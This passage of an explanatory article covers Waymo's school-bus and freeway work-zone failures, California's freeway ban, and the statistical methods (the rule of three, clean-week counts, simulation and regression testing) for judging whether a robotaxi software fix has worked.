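| 25 June | Waymo's cars begin returning to freeways |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
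| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall over closed freeway lanes |

In the first recall, Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the work zones, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possible cause resembles the school bus fault. If a lorry brakes hard ahead, for example, the car may treat an empty lane behind a row of cones as safer. The June update was meant to improve recognition, give work zones higher priority and make the cars slow down when they might be inside one.

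One of the people who objected in May was Elliot Slade, a passenger who, unlike a safety driver, could not take the wheel. He told CBS News that his Waymo sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance, and that he thought he was going to die.

The update may have helped. Waymo reported 13 incidents between 11 April and 18 May, while the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited three cars entering a work zone in the 19 weeks after the return to freeways. Waymo also expanded its California service area in August, which probably gave the cars more chances to make the mistake. But the DMV named only the incidents behind its decision, so there may have been others.

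The DMV judged that Waymo's cars had not improved enough and banned the freeway service, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The car on Interstate 280 had encountered a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. This situation is closer to those in Waymo's manual traffic control recall, which also involved officers, than to a row of cones. Waymo filed that recall on the same day as its second freeway recall.

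Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets. The Straits Times reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed the second recall. Meanwhile, it continued testing on freeways with safety drivers.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Whenever someone raised one of these failures, Waymo pointed to its overall safety. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Potter reports that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries.

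NPR notes that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company also had more cars on the road.

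Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes in California in 2026, up to 19 November. These figures don't account for the miles each company drove, so they mostly reflect the size of Waymo's fleet. They also don't show who caused the crashes.

Koopman thinks Waymo's claims are overstated and that it will take years to know the net effect on safety. He points out that Waymo drove most of its miles with earlier versions of the software. The school bus fault supports his point, because Waymo says it appeared with a release in August 2025, after the cars had driven 100 million miles.

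Like the blocked ambulance in Austin, most of these failures don't appear in the crash record, because Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the freeway closures. (In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, which both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.)

A reader of Koopman's newsletter asked whether many fewer deaths overall would justify worse driving in a few rare situations. Koopman replied that society will judge robotaxis incident by incident, even if that isn't the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds. He wants a robotaxi to be at least as safe as a careful, competent driver in every situation.

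Applying such a demanding standard everywhere could delay cars that would save lives. In Austin, though, Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses during pick-up and drop-off and continued driving everywhere else, much as it did with roads that were likely to flood.

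## How can anyone tell that a correction has worked?

A developer who has fixed a fault usually points to a clean record since the fix. How much that record proves depends mainly on how many chances the cars had to fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus in a share p of its encounters, and that each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

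(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after n encounters without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At any higher rate, a run of n encounters without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. A thousand are not enough, because a car that fails on average once in 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 without failing. If the car fails once during the test, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so the developer needs about 4,700 encounters in all.

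In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths. They started from a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

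Waymo alone had passed 200 million driverless miles by 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars, that distance would only be enough to show a rate below 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, which could still be worse than the human rate. Koopman notes that most of those miles also came from earlier versions of the software.

### Counting clean weeks in Austin

Waymo hasn't published how many stopped school buses its cars meet in Austin, so outsiders have to measure violations per week rather than per encounter. In autumn 2025, the cars passed stopped buses about 1.5 times a week. If violations happen independently at a rate of λ a week, the chance of no violations in t weeks is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ.

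| Improvement to demonstrate | Weekly rate to rule out | Clean school weeks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall at all | 1.5 | 2 |
| Half the old rate | 0.75 | 4 |
| A tenth of the old rate | 0.15 | 20 |
| A hundredth of the old rate | 0.015 | 200 |

The old rate is uncertain because it comes from only 19 violations in about 12 and a half weeks. A true rate anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4 a week could plausibly have produced that many. If the true rate was 0.9, showing a tenfold fall would take 33 weeks without a violation.

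Waymo told Reuters in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. The last violation on the public record happened on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Waymo's statement came almost 33 weeks later, but school buses don't run their normal routes in the summer holidays. If classes ended in late May, the spring term accounts for about nine of those weeks. *Austin leaders urge drivers to be cautious as school starts* (Aldis, 2026) reports that school resumed on 18 August, which adds 12. These 21 school weeks are just enough to support a tenfold fall.

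The last week or so of that run is less certain because citations take time. On 20 November 2025, Austin ISD wrote that it had learned of three more violations in the previous two days, although the latest had happened on 14 November.

The number of encounters per week has probably changed too. If Waymo's cars now encounter twice as many stopped buses per week as in autumn 2025, the 21 weeks contain as many chances to fail as 42 did then, and the evidence is twice as strong. But Aldis also reports that the district moved its high-school stops to shared hubs, which may mean that Waymo's cars encounter fewer stops.

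Cameras miss some violations, but this affects the comparison with 2025 less than it affects the estimate of the true rate. If the cameras and the people reviewing the footage catch half of all violations in both periods, the true rate is twice the recorded one, but the tenfold fall still holds.

The 21 weeks without a violation are poor evidence that the software fix in Waymo's recall worked, because at least six violations in Austin followed that fix, or roughly 0.4 per school week. At that rate, the chance of such a run is less than 1 in 1,000, so something else probably changed, in the software or in how often the cars met buses.

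NHTSA's own count would help, but the agency keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin, while the district documented 19, and that the agency's recall query is not a finding that the fix failed.

### From weeks to encounters

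In January 2026, Waymo claimed that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the United States, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). If that means 2,000 a week, the cars would have 42,000 encounters in 21 school weeks. If they handled all of them without a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 14,000.

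However, Waymo didn't define an encounter, and a moving bus with its lights off doesn't test whether a car will stop. If only one encounter in ten involved a bus with its signals on, and only a quarter of those buses had cameras, citations would cover 1,050 relevant encounters, and the limit would be about 1 in 350. Both shares are guesses, but together they change the limit by a factor of 40.

The same gap makes it hard to check Waymo's claim that its cars are better than human drivers around school buses. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, gives an estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year by human drivers, but that isn't a failure rate either, because it doesn't include the times drivers stopped. Human behaviour also changes. In Austin, violations fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to just over 7,000 after the district put cameras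 on its buses, according to School Transportation News.

### Failures that come in clusters

The formulas treat every failure as a separate event, but cars running the same software often make the same mistake in the same place. On 18 May 2026, for example, seven Waymos drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area.

In the spring, Waymo reported 13 work-zone incidents in about five and a half weeks, or 2.4 a week. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the next work-zone incident that California's regulator named was on 5 November, 19 weeks later. Nineteen weeks without a named incident put the rate below about 0.16 a week, so on 4 November Waymo could have claimed a fifteenfold improvement.

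But the 13 incidents happened on only three days. Counting days instead of cars gives a spring rate of 0.55 a week and reduces the improvement to a factor of about three and a half. Even a rate of 0.16 a week means a failure about every six weeks. On 5 November, three cars entered the same closed work zone.

### Replays, variations, staged tests and real service

Developers don't have to rely on road records alone. They can combine four kinds of proof, each with different gaps.

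| Proof | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the failed scene in simulation | The new software avoids that mistake in that scene | Whether it makes the mistake elsewhere |
| Varied simulated versions | The fix works across the variations that engineers chose | Variations they didn't think of, and errors in the simulator |
| Staged tests with real buses, sirens and officers | The car copes with real signals, using its real sensors | Failures too rare to appear in a few dozen runs |
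| Monitored service on public roads | How the car performs in the real mix of encounters | Failures that nobody records |

A replay is the quickest check, but it stops being realistic once the new software acts differently from the old. After the remote assistant's wrong "No" in Austin, for example, the vehicle behind followed the Waymo past the bus. If the new software keeps the Waymo stopped in a simple replay, that vehicle will drive into it. The engineer also has to decide what the simulated assistant answers.

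Varied simulations can provide plenty of encounters. Thirty thousand without a failure put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but only for the mix of scenes in the simulator. If 2% of real bus stops have a feature the simulator lacks, such as a bend that hides the stop arm, and the car fails at half of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 100, however many simulated encounters it handles correctly.

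Staged tests use real light and real sensors, but they are slow. If the two cars in Waymo's four-hour session with the Austin district had each attempted a stop every five minutes, they would have had 96 encounters. Cars that fail one encounter in 100 would have a 38% chance of passing all 96. Staged tests are better suited to answering a specific question, such as what the car does when a lorry hides the officer directing it.

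Monitored service is the only one of the four that includes the real mix of streets, other drivers and remote assistants, but it also exposes the public to any remaining faults. More than one observer should do the monitoring, because each will miss something. For example, Waymo found the first known event in its recall report to NHTSA through its own monitoring, and the event led to no citation.

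Comparing two such lists gives a rough idea of how many violations both observers miss. Suppose cameras record 20 violations, the company finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The cameras caught 10 of the company's 15, or two thirds. If they catch two thirds of all violations, the true total is about 30, five more than the 25 on the combined lists. This assumes that the two observers miss violations independently, which may not be true if both miss more violations in the dark.

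### Checking the simulator

A pass in simulation is useful only if the simulator matches reality. Engineers check this by running the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator, then comparing measurements such as when the car detects the bus, when it starts to brake and where it stops. They should decide in advance how much difference is acceptable, and include scenes that nobody used to tune the simulator.

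Another good check is whether the simulator reproduces failures that have already happened. Waymo's old software, for example, should drive past stopped buses in simulation about as often as it did on the road. If the old software also passes the test, passing it is not evidence that the new software fixed the problem.

Engineers have to repeat these comparisons for each kind of scene. A simulator may predict braking distances on a dry road accurately but render flashing lights badly. The rule of three limits this evidence as well. If the simulator and the track agree in 20 runs out of 20, they could still disagree in up to 14% of similar runs. (The exact formula gives 14%, while 3/n gives 15%, because the approximation is less accurate for small n.)

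### Checking that the fix broke nothing else

The school bus fault in Waymo's recall was a regression, meaning a software change broke something that had worked before. Waymo's cars already had features for making way for priority vehicles. According to the recall report, those features began moving cars past stopped school buses only after the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour.

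Regression testing is meant to catch such faults. The developer keeps a library of scenes that earlier versions handled correctly, runs each new version through all of them, and investigates any scene where the result gets worse. One run per scene may not be enough, because small differences in timing can change the outcome. If a new fault appears in one run out of 50, a single run will miss it 98% of the time, and the developer needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of catching it.

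The fix needs its own regression tests. Waymo's update gave priority to staying stopped for a school bus, so an engineer should check what the car does when an ambulance comes up behind it during such a stop. The engineer should also check that the car can move off once the bus has turned off its signals.

The effect of Waymo's fix is hard to measure separately because the same release contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. Installing the release in stages over 12 days would have allowed a comparison between updated cars and the rest, but at 1.5 violations a week, Austin would have had fewer than three in that time, too few for the comparison to be useful.

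### What regulators ask for

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets vehicle rules that many countries outside Europe also use. Its guidelines recommend validating automated driving through a combination of simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of how the developer manages safety, and monitoring once the vehicles are in service. UNECE expects developers to justify their simulations by comparing them with physical tests. It scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a binding regulation with similar requirements.

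In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, without seeking approval before sale. States can add conditions for driverless service. California's AB 1777, signed in 2024, allows police to report a driverless car's traffic violations to the state's DMV. In December 2025, the DMV was still working out the details, including possible penalties, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. From 1 July 2026, the law also requires companies to give emergency officials a dedicated phone line and a way to talk to someone through the car. If officials ask a company to keep its cars out of an area, the company has two minutes to direct the cars to leave or avoid it.

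These requirements should help a firefighter deal with a robotaxi that is in the way. They don't show that the car will recognise the next fire engine. Police reports would give the DMV a better record of failures, but the DMV would still need the number of successful encounters to calculate a failure rate.

### Whether to stop service until the fix is proven

Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stay off the road during school bus hours until it could "guarantee" compliance, because children were crossing in front of the buses while Waymo was still working on the problem. But no period without violations, however long, can guarantee that a car will never fail.

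Waymo refused to suspend service and said it believed its November update was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It also pointed to its overall crash record. If its cars are safer than human drivers, suspending service could increase risk by replacing some robotaxi trips with human-driven ones. This is a serious argument, but a crash rate averaged over all driving doesn't show how safe the cars are around school buses.

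The federal regulator, NHTSA, responded only by asking Waymo whether it would stop service at school bus hours, while California's DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways. The DMV cited the danger to construction workers, and Waymo stressed that the recent incidents in work zones had caused no collisions or injuries. The DMV wants "effective corrective actions" before it lifts the ban, but it doesn't say in its public statement how many encounters without an incident that would take.

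Koopman's narrower proposal is to keep the cars away from stopped school buses until a fix works, but cars that avoid school buses can't build up a record of stopping for them. To build that record, a company could test around school buses with safety drivers, as Waymo did on freeways after suspending its driverless rides there, and count every necessary takeover as a failure.

The return to driverless service could then depend on a limit agreed in advance. Suppose Waymo had promised to withdraw its cars during school bus hours after the first new violation. If the fix had done nothing, there would have been a 95% chance of a withdrawal within two school weeks. But even if the fix had cut violations tenfold, there would have been a 95% chance of a withdrawal within 20 school weeks. A limit on the number of violations per stopped school bus would be fairer to Waymo, but the district could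 enforce it only if Waymo disclosed how many stopped school buses its cars meet.
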